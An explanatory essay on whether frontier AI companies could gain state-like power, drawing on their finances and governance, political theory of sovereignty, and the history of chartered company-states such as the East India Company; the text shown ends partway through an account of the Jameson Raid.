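# Could frontier AI developers acquire quasi-sovereign power, and how would anyone notice?

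## AI companies and the powers that states normally hold

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Such a model is a very large computer program that acquires its abilities from data during a long and costly training process. It can then write text and software, analyse documents, or work through long computer tasks with little supervision. At the end of 2026, only a few companies can afford to build the strongest models. Investors value some of these companies at more than a trillion dollars, armed forces use their products, and they write many of the safety rules for their own industry. These facts have prompted a debate about whether such companies could acquire powers that people normally expect only a state to hold.

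### The developers and who controls them

Three American companies lead the field: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls them the largest engines of AI innovation. They compete with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which trains AI models as well as launching rockets, and with Meta, which owns Facebook. Amazon released its first open model, one that anyone can download and run, in early December 2026. Nvidia is often listed with these companies, but its main business is selling the chips the others depend on.

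China also has strong developers. Segal counts fifteen notable Chinese models in 2024, compared with forty American and three European ones. But Segal sees little question that the Chinese Communist Party commands the country's technology firms, even where their interests diverge from the party's. The possibility that a developer could outgrow its own government's control is therefore most serious in the United States.

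A developer's ownership determines who would wield any power it gained. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 that subsidiary has been a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft roughly 27%, with current and former staff and other investors holding the rest. Later funding rounds will have shifted those proportions. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a reading of the deal by public-interest advocates, the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, and it alone may appoint the company's directors, but others share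 the right to dismiss them. The two bodies are less separate than this structure suggests, because at the restructuring all but one of the Foundation's directors also took voting seats on the company's board, which the Foundation supervises. The directors who sit on both boards include Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026, has a more unusual structure. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the sale, describes several classes of share with very different rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. A separate company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on everything put to shareholders generally, including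 the choice of the remaining directors. An investor who bought every Anthropic share on the stock exchange could still be outvoted on all of these matters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of an earlier version of the filing, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

Google DeepMind belongs to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. Alphabet's two founders hold shares with extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. In each of these companies, a small group can stick to its plans even if most investors object.

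### What they sell and what they need

Developers mostly sell access to their models. Individuals subscribe to chatbots, and businesses pay by usage to run models in their own software, with programming among the most important uses. OpenAI also sells advertising and a line of cybersecurity products. Anthropic leans towards business customers. It reported that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the preceding twelve months, over twelve times as many as a year before.

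To supply all this, a developer needs very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house and cool them, and enough electricity to run them. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. A developer also needs researchers who know how to train a frontier model, but there are few of them and companies compete hard to hire them. Above all, it needs capital, because it must pay for chips and buildings long before customers pay for the results.

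Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. Anthropic (2026) announced that its share sale and an accompanying private sale had raised about $119.5 billion before fees, nearly all of it for the company itself. The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most of the world's advanced chips. These firms design, make or rent out the hardware Anthropic runs on, and Google is also a direct rival. Their shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. Even so, Anthropic is far from self-sufficient. It owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars over the coming years, and any account of its power has to consider that they could stop delivering.

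OpenAI is under more strain. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites reports that the company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. However, a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

### Revenue, valuation and the comparison with countries

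Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2025. Four such quarters would make $68 billion. Forlini writes that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations. OpenAI says that it is growing rapidly. The two companies' figures are not exactly comparable, because an annualised figure scales up revenue from a period that may be a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini which method it uses.

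Valuations are far larger. Anthropic's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and close to $2.2 trillion by 3 December, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). SpaceX was worth about $1.95 trillion in November, including its rocket and satellite businesses as well as AI. Apple was worth $5.1 trillion, Microsoft $3.8 trillion and Nvidia $3.6 trillion. OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so the best available figure is $1.25 trillion, which Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, gives for a funding round in early November. Investors in that round bought less than 1% of the company, and the valuation applies the price they paid to all of it.

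*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes companies "the size of industrialized nations". Such comparisons usually set a company's valuation beside a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. By that measure, Anthropic is about as big as Canada, whose GDP is a little above $2 trillion.

Comparing a company's valuation with a country's GDP is a mistake, because GDP is a flow, the output of a single year, while a valuation is a stock, today's price for all the profits investors expect the company to make in the future, with distant profits counting for less than near ones. If a company were certain to earn a profit P every year forever, and investors wanted a yearly return of r, the company would be worth P divided by r. At a return of 5%, a valuation of $2.2 trillion corresponds to a permanent profit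 of $110 billion a year. Valued the same way, a country's output of $2.2 trillion a year forever would be worth $44 trillion.

Most of those profits have also not been earned yet. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic's third quarter, which comes to a profit of a little under $2 billion. At that pace the company would need almost three hundred years to earn its market value. Investors are betting that profit will grow enormously. That is not absurd after a twelvefold rise in revenue, but they could be wrong, and the price they are willing to pay changes quickly. Between 19 November and 3 December, Anthropic's share price rose by about a quarter without a matching increase in its chips, staff or customers, or in its power over anyone.

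It is fairer to compare a company's revenue with a government's revenue, since both are money an organisation collects in a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $118 billion a year at their latest rates. The US federal government collects more than $5 trillion, over forty times as much.

Valuations still matter, because a high share price lets a company turn small slices of ownership into large amounts of cash, as Anthropic's sale in November shows. Some like-for-like comparisons also put the companies far ahead of governments. Segal contrasts the $3.3 billion or so that Washington put into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The categories differ somewhat, since the private figure covers much besides research, but both are yearly spending, and the gap is wide enough to remain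 after considerable adjustment. The companies outspend the state on building advanced AI, though the state is much larger in nearly every other respect.

### What states do, and what they hand to others

What a company does is a better guide than its size to whether it resembles a state. States use force, through police, prisons and armies, and forbid most other people to do so. They levy taxes, which, unlike prices, nobody may decline to pay. They make laws that bind people who never agreed to them, and run courts that settle disputes and can compel the loser to comply. They conduct foreign relations by making treaties, sending ambassadors and imposing sanctions. They also provide essential services such as roads, water and schooling, or ensure that someone else does. A task that a state normally performs or authorises is a public function.

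States have always relied on outsiders for some of these tasks, and three long-standing ways of doing so come up often in the debate about AI companies.

A charter is a legal document by which a ruler or legislature creates an organisation and sets out what it may do. European monarchs used charters to give trading companies a monopoly over commerce with distant regions, and sometimes powers well beyond commerce. The modern equivalent is the certificate of incorporation, a more modest document that anyone can file with a public office to form a company. Anthropic's certificate, filed in Delaware, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Public authorities still have some control over such documents. OpenAI completed its restructuring only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California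 and Delaware.

A public utility is a company that supplies something most people need, such as electricity or water. A second set of pipes or cables down every street would be wasteful, so governments often let one company serve a whole area. In exchange, they usually control its prices and require it to serve everyone there who pays. AI developers set their own prices and largely choose their own customers, so they are not public utilities.

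A regulator is a public body with legal authority to make rules for an industry, check that companies follow them and punish those that do not. Anthropic could not complete its public offering until one such body, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, had declared its paperwork effective. The commission did so on 18 November, one day before trading began. Its job in such a case is to make the company disclose what investors need to know, not to decide whether the shares are a good buy. Anthropic had to print a notice that the commission had neither approved nor disapproved the shares, and that telling anyone otherwise is a criminal offence.

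American law has no regulator of comparable reach for advanced AI as such. VandeHei and Allen describe a largely hands-off federal government and leading companies that police themselves under a voluntary framework, which the White House endorsed in September 2026, while drawing up their own plans to share out their wealth. They point out that in the modern era Washington has done both jobs, through regulation, taxation and public spending. Segal goes further, arguing that technology companies' power is becoming comparable in some respects to that of countries. In Segal's view, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models left open whether companies or the state should govern AI.

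AI companies' money and the limited rules that bind them give some reason to ask whether a frontier developer could acquire powers of this kind and hold them so that no government could readily take them back. There is also some reason to doubt it, because the companies depend on suppliers, investors and customers.

People outside an AI company might not notice it acquiring such power. The laboratories, as Segal notes, hold most of the knowledge about what the newest models can do and where they fail, and they understand their technology better than the officials who might regulate it. Even basic financial facts can be hard to get. Anthropic now has to publish its accounts, but OpenAI is still privately held and does not have to, and much of what outsiders know about its revenue comes from leaks.

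## What quasi-sovereign power means

To notice a company acquiring the powers of a state, people need to know what would count as having them. The political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, in *Technopolarity* (2023), described the largest technology companies as sovereign actors in the digital realms they control. According to Politique étrangère's *How technology is reshaping the world order* (2026), prominent scholars call such companies "new governors". Both descriptions could fit anything from a website that bans a politician to a company with its own army. A useful definition has to separate those cases, and political theory already contains most of the parts for one.

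### Force and power

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. People other than soldiers and police officers also use force, as when a doorman throws out a drunk, but in a modern state they have a right to do so only as far as the state permits.

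Weber did not think anyone could define the state by its aims, and history supports his view. Governments have run railways and sold salt, and in some cities they once left firefighting to insurance companies. Any list of public functions can therefore only describe what states normally do at a particular time and place. Weber also wrote that modern states formed when monarchs took the means of war, administration and finance from people who had owned them in their own right. A government that rents its essential computer systems from a company slightly reverses that process.

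AI companies have no soldiers, so a definition built on force alone would miss most of what worries people about them. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a broader definition, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway, but a policeman who turns them off their usual route does.

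Dahl turned this into a measure. If B does something with probability p₁ when A acts and probability p₂ when A does not, A's power over B in that respect is p₁ − p₂. In an invented example, the Senate has a 40% chance of raising taxes if the president goes on television to ask for it and a 10% chance otherwise, so the president's power is 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, A has no power, however often B does what A wants. An AI company that campaigns against a bill and sees it fail has shown no power if the bill was going to fail anyway.

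Dahl also distinguished the base of someone's power (the resources they can draw on) from its means (how they use those resources) and its scope (what they can get others to do). Money, chips and a model that no rival can match are all bases, and they give a company power only if it can use them to change what somebody does. Dahl saw no valid way to combine the scope of power, the number of people affected and the change in probabilities into one scale. A professor can make ten students turn up for a Friday exam, and a police department can stop half the motorists on a street from overstaying, but we have no good way to say which has more power. It is equally hard to compare a company that can sway one defence ministry with one that can inconvenience a billion people.

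### Sovereignty comes in parts

Employers, landlords and football clubs all have power in this sense. States also have sovereignty. *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) distinguishes four meanings of the term in current use. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states that an entity is competent to make treaties. Domestic sovereignty is authority within a country and the practical ability to exercise it. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border, such as goods, money, people and diseases. Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is freedom from any outside authority.

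Krasner distinguishes the right to do something from the ability to do it. A government has an undisputed right to police its border, even if it cannot stop smugglers from crossing.

AI companies hold very little sovereignty of any of these kinds. No state recognises OpenAI or Anthropic as a state, and both companies are subject to American law. AI companies can still reduce a government's sovereignty without gaining any themselves. For example, a government that cannot stop its citizens from using a foreign chatbot has lost some control over its border, but the chatbot's maker does not govern those citizens.

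Some people will object that "quasi-sovereign" is a contradiction, because to be sovereign is to have nobody above you. On this view, a company is a subject like any other if the government can overrule it, and has replaced the government as sovereign if not. Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, the classic theorists of sovereignty, thought along similar lines. Both lived through Europe's religious wars and wanted a highly centralised authority that nobody had a right to revolt against.

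Krasner points out that no country has put that vision into practice. In the 1990s Zaire had full recognition abroad but little effective government at home. The eastern European countries of the Soviet bloc were also recognised, but Moscow had deeply penetrated their institutions. Members of the European Union have used their right to make treaties to place a court above themselves. By contrast, Krasner (2013), in *Recognition*, described Somaliland as governing itself effectively when no other state recognised it. Krasner found every combination of recognition, autonomy and effective government somewhere in the world, so on this view sovereignty is "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together".

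These examples answer the claim that partial sovereignty is incoherent, but they do not settle whether a company could have it, because they are all territories with governments. The objection is right that somebody gets the final word in a direct conflict over a single matter, but the winner can differ from one matter to the next. A government that could close a company's offices tomorrow might still be unable to replace the software that pays its pensions.

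### A working definition

As a working definition, a company has quasi-sovereign power if it passes all three of these tests: it can perform a function normally reserved to states, it can exercise that power over people outside the company, and no government can promptly override or withdraw the power without intolerable consequences.

The function has to be a public one, such as deciding who owes tax and how much. A company that only sells software to a tax office is doing ordinary business.

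The power also has to reach people outside the company, because every employer makes rules for its staff and can dismiss those who break them. Customers count as outsiders, but a company has little power over customers who can easily switch to a rival, even while they are bound by its terms of service.

The last test is revocability, meaning how quickly a government can take the power back and what harm or expense that would cause. The government might override a single decision or withdraw the whole function, and one can be much easier than the other. If a state gave the company the power, the company has delegated authority. The state normally keeps a legal right to reclaim that authority, but the right is of little use if exercising it would stop hospitals from working.

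"Promptly" and "tolerable" have no fixed thresholds. A delay of an hour might be too long in air defence, while a year might be acceptable in school inspection. The cost a government will tolerate is partly a political choice. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) that China broke up technology companies between 2020 and 2023, splitting Alibaba into six and wiping trillions of dollars off share values. The Chinese government accepted those losses, but the US government or the EU might not. The same company can therefore be easier to restrain under one government than under another.

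Governments often hesitate to rein in technology companies because, as Politique étrangère notes, they depend on them for economic growth and national security. Hesitation by itself is weak evidence of quasi-sovereign power, since a government may leave a company alone because it likes the results. A better test is whether the government could still act if it strongly opposed something the company did.

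### Two identical companies

Imagine that two countries have each hired an AI company to run their pension system. The two companies are identical, with the same model, chips, revenue and contract. Either government may lawfully end its contract at any time. The first government has kept a second system in working order, with enough trained officials to run it, and could switch over in a day. The second government scrapped its old system and let the officials go. If it ended the contract, nobody would receive a pension for a year.

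The two companies look much the same as long as both do as they are told. Suppose each government plans a new tax on AI companies, and each company threatens to leave if the plan goes ahead. Without a threat, either government would drop the plan with a probability of, say, 0.1. The threat might raise that to 0.15 in the first country and to 0.8 in the second. On Dahl's measure, the first company has a power of 0.05 over its government in this matter, and the second has a power of 0.7.

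The difference comes from the spare system and the trained officials, which belong to the government rather than the companies. Someone who watched only the companies' profits or technical abilities would miss it. The second government might have reached this position through a series of savings that seemed sensible, without anybody planning it.

AI companies have customers in many countries, but perhaps only one government can switch them off. In The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), Ross Douthat raises the possibility that, if AI models permeate the world's economies and America both makes and regulates them, the US government will control the on-off switch. A French ministry that relied on such a model would lose some of its independence, as much to Washington as to the company. The company itself would hold quasi-sovereign power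 over French citizens only if Washington could not restrain it either, though the French might not find that distinction reassuring.

### Wealth, monopoly, lobbying and contracts

Much of what people dislike about large companies does not meet this definition. Wealth is a base of power in Dahl's sense, but a company can be very wealthy and still command nobody outside its own staff.

A monopoly comes closer to quasi-sovereign power. A company with no rivals can charge outsiders more than they would otherwise pay, and governments can find it hard to break up. Chesterman notes that American regulators have sued most of the largest technology companies and failed in their cases against Microsoft and Meta. But charging for a product is not a public function, however high the price. A monopolist would take on a public function if it began to decide who may trade at all, or to settle traders' disputes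 without appeal.

Lobbying leaves the decision with an official, who can refuse. In *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on technology billionaires, the political theorist Alina Utrata contrasts older kinds of corporate influence, which work by getting somebody in government to act, with the power of a company that runs a computer system on which a state depends. Such a company can turn the system off itself. On Utrata's account, Elon Musk could do this with the Starlink satellite service in Ukraine without persuading any Ukrainian official.

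Government contractors often perform public functions that affect people outside the company. But they work on the government's terms, and the government can replace them when the contract ends. A contractor can acquire quasi-sovereign power only if the government loses the ability to manage without the contractor, as the second government did in the pension example.

### Hard cases

A guard in a shopping centre uses force on members of the public, so the guard's employer passes the first two tests, but it clearly fails the third. The guard has only the rights that the law allows, the police can take over within minutes, and a court can punish any excess.

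A private prison is a less simple case. Confining people is one of the most central public functions, and prisoners cannot choose another provider. A court can still order an inmate's release that same day, so individual decisions are easy to override, but the government could need much longer to take back the whole function. If every public prison is full, a government in a dispute with the operator has nowhere else to put several thousand people, and it may have to accept terms it dislikes until it has built more cells. Such an operator would have some quasi-sovereign power over how the prison is run, but none over who is sent there.

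Suppose a card network stops handling payments in an entire country. Governments normally impose economic sanctions, and this one affects everyone in the country who owns a card. If the network is obeying its home government, the power belongs to that government. If the network acted on its own, its home government could probably order it to reconnect, in which case the company fails the third test. The most troubling case is one where the home government could intervene but chooses not to, and the country has no payment system of its own. The company still lacks quasi-sovereign power under the strict definition, but the affected people's own government can't help them. Even a clumsy domestic payment system would make them far less dependent on the network.

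Some plans for company towns would hand public functions to companies outright. Atal and colleagues recount that in 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting any technology company that bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion impose taxes and set up school districts and courts. The governor dropped the plan after an immediate backlash. Documents promoting Starbase, Musk's plan for a town around SpaceX's operations in Texas, describe a town that would appoint its own environmental regulators and protect the company from lawsuits by non-residents.

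A town like this would easily pass the first test. It would also pass the second, because employees' families and other residents are outsiders even if the employees are not. But its powers would come from state law, so the legislature could repeal them. Repeal would become harder once thousands of people lived in company houses and sent their children to company-run schools.

The last case is a laboratory that refuses a military customer, or sets conditions on the sale. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a request of this kind. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as asking that Claude not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Suppliers turn down customers all the time, and doing so is not a public function. The refusal causes the armed forces some delay and expense if they can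 buy a similar model elsewhere. But if their plans depend on that model and they have no substitute, the company's conditions start to work as a veto over defence policy. The company's capability lead, meaning how far its best system is ahead of its rivals' best, may therefore decide whether a refusal is an ordinary business decision or an exercise of quasi-sovereign power. Even with a large lead, the company would fail the third test if the government could force it to supply the model.

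### Broader and narrower accounts

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, who founded Eurasia Group, has done the most to popularise the view that technology companies rival states. *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (Bremmer, 2021) pointed to the days after the attack on the US Capitol that January. Without any instruction from government, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, several payment and shopping companies cut him off, and Amazon, Apple and Google expelled Parler, a social network that rioters had used. *The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer, 2025) added the example of Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack.

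These episodes are good evidence that technology companies are geopolitical actors, in the sense that their choices alter what governments and armies can do. Quasi-sovereign power requires much more than that. Publishers and shops have always chosen whom to serve, and Congress could have passed a law requiring the companies to carry Trump's posts. Bremmer concedes that corporations are creations of the state and that their servers, staff and money sit in territory that states control. Daniel Drezner, in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, rejects the idea of technopolarity altogether.

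By 2025 Bremmer worried less that companies would displace governments than that the two would merge, with American technology leaders shaping public policy under the government's protection. This complicates the working definition, because if the people who hold a power also control the officials who could revoke it, the power is formally revocable but nobody will revoke it. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, who contributed to Atal and colleagues' collection, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same closeness. They see technology billionaires as increasingly dependent on the American state, which has drawn them into its rivalry with China. Both readings can be true of different companies, or of one company in different years.

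Chesterman gives a legal account. States keep formidable powers over private AI companies, markets and inputs such as advanced chips, but the companies decide which frontier models to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them. International law has limited influence over those decisions because it mainly addresses states. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 United Nations agreement, member states commit to keeping their own digital laws in line with international law but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights.

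Deciding when to release a product is not normally a state's job, so these decisions mostly fail the first test today. There is a good case for making them a public function, since governments license medicines and nuclear reactors, but few have done this for AI models. On the third test, Chesterman argues that a state could take power back from a company by regulating it, breaking it up or nationalising it, as Britain did with the East India Company in 1858. He sees no current appetite for anything so drastic.

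Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs set a far higher bar in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Their definition covers cases in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes structurally entrenched. Acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment are all necessary. A company that took control of a small country's borders for ten years would have quasi-sovereign power but would not meet this definition, because most of the world's people would be unaffected and the arrangement might be reversible. Conversely, a government that used AI to make its own rule permanent could meet it without any company gaining power. Stead and Hobbs call the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic a warning shot, and under their definition the danger could come from either the government or the company.

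The two definitions overlap most on entrenchment. Stead and Hobbs list several ways power could become impossible to contest. Societies might come to depend on AI systems because the alternatives have disappeared. Automation might also remove the leverage that people have always had because rulers needed their labour, military service and cooperation in government. Both have already partly happened to the second government in the pension example, which scrapped the alternative and dismissed the officials whose cooperation the company would otherwise have needed.

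## Chartered companies that governed: how delegated power became independent

At least one company has passed all three tests. In the eighteenth century the English East India Company fought wars, ran courts and taxed millions of people who had never done business with it, and for decades no government could readily stop it. Historians use the term company-state for a trading company that also governed, with its own soldiers, courts, taxes or treaties. *Come smantellare la più grande azienda del mondo* (Dalrymple, 2026), the Italian edition of historian William Dalrymple's August essay in the New York Times, points out that the Company, not the British state, conquered India between 1756 and 1803, from a small office in London. The Company started with powers lent by the Crown, so its history shows how delegated authority can become hard for a government to take back.

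### What the charters granted

The Dutch charter of 1602 contains the clearest list of powers. The States General, the assembly of the Dutch Republic's provinces, merged several trading companies into the Dutch East India Company (VOC). For twenty-one years, nobody else could sail from the republic to Asia, on pain of losing ship and cargo (Reynders, 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). East of the Cape of Good Hope, the VOC could make contracts with princes, build forts, appoint governors, keep soldiers and install judges.

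The States General required the VOC to make those contracts in the republic's name. The company's governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty to the States General as well as to the company. The VOC had to submit its appointments for approval when its ships came home. Fleet commanders had to report in writing on each voyage, and the company had to hold a general audit every ten years. When a director died, the provincial authorities chose the successor from three candidates. The republic invested the company's payment for the charter in the company, and so shared in its profits and losses. But the charter also barred the state from using the company's ships, cannon or ammunition without the company's consent.

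The English company began with fewer powers than the Dutch one. Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia and let it make laws and punish offenders, as long as its laws did not conflict with England's. *The Rise of the Company-State*, a collection of documents with commentary, notes that only the Dutch company had explicit powers to wage war and conduct diplomacy. The English company acquired them gradually. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) reports that the company could at first fight only with the Crown's ships. From 1661 it could raise its own forces, choose their commanders and make peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1669 it received Bombay, along with "Sovereignty of the said Port and Island", and by 1677 it could mint its own money.

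Governments delegated so much power because they could not do the job themselves. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, explain that European rulers had little money and little ability to send force across an ocean. Voyages to Asia needed investors who would leave their capital in place for years, and rulers could reward them with a monopoly at no cost to the treasury. Rulers also had no good way to supervise people on the other side of the world. The French, Portuguese and Danish monarchies copied the form, but they would not leave the management to others or even protect private investors' capital, and their companies failed. The independence that later alarmed the British Parliament was therefore part of why company-states worked.

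The Dutch conditions did not keep the VOC aligned with the republic's policy for long. When the republic made peace with Portugal in 1641, the treaty officially bound the VOC too. But the company was driving the Portuguese out of Asia, and according to VOC Warfare's *Calling the shots*, it did everything it could to postpone the peace and make more conquests. The written reports and ratified appointments reached the States General only as fast as ships could carry them. In a 2020 review for the London Review of Books, the historian Linda Colley quotes a VOC official as saying that the gentlemen at home could decide as they saw fit, but "we do things here as we best understand and decide them".

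### From a privilege to a right

Srivastava examined whether the English company came to think of itself as sovereign, using the records of all 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. The directors met three times a week and the shareholders every quarter. Srivastava was able to use the full set once the British Library allowed people to photograph the records.

The term "sovereignty" was not yet well established, so a search for the word would have missed much of the evidence. Srivastava instead derived categories from the documents and found that directors usually claimed sovereignty by talking about the Company's rights. For the years 1750 to 1775, Srivastava counted how often the Company's sovereignty came up as an item of business at directors' meetings. The count rose in years when the Company was settling terms with a rival, such as the French company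 in 1753 and the VOC in 1761. It was high again from 1765 to 1767, after the Company won the right to tax Bengal, and highest in 1773, when Parliament was passing a law to regulate the Company. Srivastava attributes much of this pattern to peace negotiations, which forced the Company to state what it owned and on whose authority.

The directors' wording also changed. When they petitioned Parliament against a competitor in 1698, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". A privilege is something that a superior grants and may withdraw. In the dispute of 1772 and 1773 they spoke only of rights, and they appealed to the law of the land and the public faith of the nation as well as to their charter. Robert Clive, the officer who had conquered Bengal for the Company, had spoken more bluntly in 1769, when he told Parliament that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous,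 fruitful country" with an army of fifty thousand. He did not mention that anyone had delegated this power to them.

This is good evidence that the Company's claims changed, but weaker evidence that its beliefs did. The count starts in 1750, so it doesn't show how often directors discussed such things in the 1680s. Around 1686 they already held that the sovereignty of Crown and Parliament reached no further than England, Wales and the border town of Berwick-upon-Tweed. The petitions of 1773 were also written to oppose a bill, and a company in that position would probably call its powers rights whatever its directors privately thought. The Company had certainly become more powerful. By 1769 it could back its claims with force, whereas before 1750, Colley writes, it rarely had more than a thousand troops in India and depended on local rulers who generally refused to let it build forts.

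### From Plassey to Crown rule

In June 1757 Clive defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey. For some years the Company governed through a nawab it had chosen, partly because other Europeans might have refused to recognise it as the ruler. In 1765 it obtained the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes, from the Mughal emperor. This gave it ten million taxpayers, twice the population of England.

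Parliament noticed quickly. In 1767 the East India Company's directors announced that the public had no claim on Bengal's tax revenue, and a parliamentary inquiry followed. Lord Chatham argued that Bengal legally belonged to the Crown. In the settlement, the Company kept Bengal and agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, which gave the government a financial interest in the arrangement Parliament had been investigating.

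The Company could not keep up the payments. Dalrymple writes that a famine, made worse by the Company's negligence, killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people. In the summer of 1772 the Company ran out of money, just as a banker who had speculated in its shares fled and set off a financial crisis across Britain. The Company's stock was a major support for British public credit, and about 40% of members of the House of Commons owned some. The state lent the Company £1.4 million according to Dalrymple, or £1.5 million according to Srivastava. To help it earn the money back, Parliament let it ship its unsold tea directly to America, which provoked the Boston Tea Party.

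In 1773 Parliament resolved that the Company's territories and its military and civil powers "of right belong to the State". The directors answered that they would rather refuse the bailout than accept its terms. The Regulating Act that year was milder than the resolution. It created a governor-general for the Company's Indian possessions, but Lord North, the prime minister, chose not to press the question of who owned Bengal. He also left the Company's monopoly in place, because it was the main way of bringing Indian revenue to Britain.

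The new arrangement faced a test in 1782, when Parliament called on the directors to remove the governor-general, Warren Hastings, over the imprisonment of an Indian ruler. The directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October, after Hastings gained ground in a war, and he stayed in office until 1785.

A bill to put the Company under a council appointed by ministers failed in the House of Lords in 1783. Pitt's India Act of 1784 succeeded by having six commissioners share supervision of the government of India with the directors. It also banned further schemes of conquest. Parliament tried Hastings from 1788 to 1795 for his conduct in India, and acquitted him. Later Acts ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and all its trading in 1833, leaving it as an administrator. The Crown took over its army and territories in 1858, after the Indian Rebellion of 1857, but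 the Company itself lasted until 1874.

How long the checks took depends on what counts as a check, so the table gives the number of years from each power to each of three possible checks.

| Power | Gained | Years to the 1773 Act | Years to the 1784 Act | Years to Crown rule (1858) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own armed forces | 1661 | 112 | 123 | 197 |
| Government of Bombay | 1669 | 104 | 115 | 189 |
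| Coinage | 1677 | 96 | 107 | 181 |
| Control of Bengal | 1757 | 16 | 27 | 101 |
| Taxation of Bengal | 1765 | 8 | 19 | 93 |

The 1784 Act is the best candidate for the first effective check, because the affair of 1782 showed that Parliament could not get a governor-general dismissed under the earlier Act. On that reading, the lag was 27 years for control of Bengal and 19 for its taxes. Even the 1784 Act was only partly effective, since the Company fought two more wars against Mysore before 1800 despite the ban on conquest. The lag is better measured from when a power became large, because a company with a thousand soldiers and one small port gave Parliament little to worry about. The figures of more than a century in the upper rows are therefore less alarming than they look.

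Very little of the delay came from ignorance. Parliament began its inquiry two years after the Company acquired the tax right, and Clive described the Company's position to members two years after that. Parliament passed a weak law four years later and a stronger one eleven years after that. The government wanted the Company's money, many members owned its shares, and its collapse would have damaged the country's credit. In terms of the working definition, withdrawing the power was legally possible but looked intolerably expensive.

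Ignorance mattered more for day-to-day decisions. A letter to India and the reply took about ten months, long enough for a governor to start a war and make peace. The directors were often as badly informed as Parliament. When they had to cut posts in India after the 1784 Act, they admitted that they often could not find out what the posts were worth. They left the first draft of the cuts to Hastings.

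### Two cases of detection

A later company shows how an armed force with a legitimate purpose can be put to another use. Britain chartered Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company in 1889 to govern and develop what became Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe and Zambia), and the company had its own mounted police. Rhodes, who was also prime minister of the Cape Colony, wanted to overthrow the government of the neighbouring Transvaal, a gold-rich Boer republic. In late 1895 the British government transferred a strip of land on the Transvaal's border to the company, ostensibly to protect a planned railway, and company police gathered there.

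On 29 December Leander Starr Jameson, the company's chief administrator, led about 500 men across the border, most of them company police. He expected an uprising in Johannesburg that never came. Jameson ignored the British high commissioner's order to turn back. He surrendered to Boer forces on 2 January 1896.

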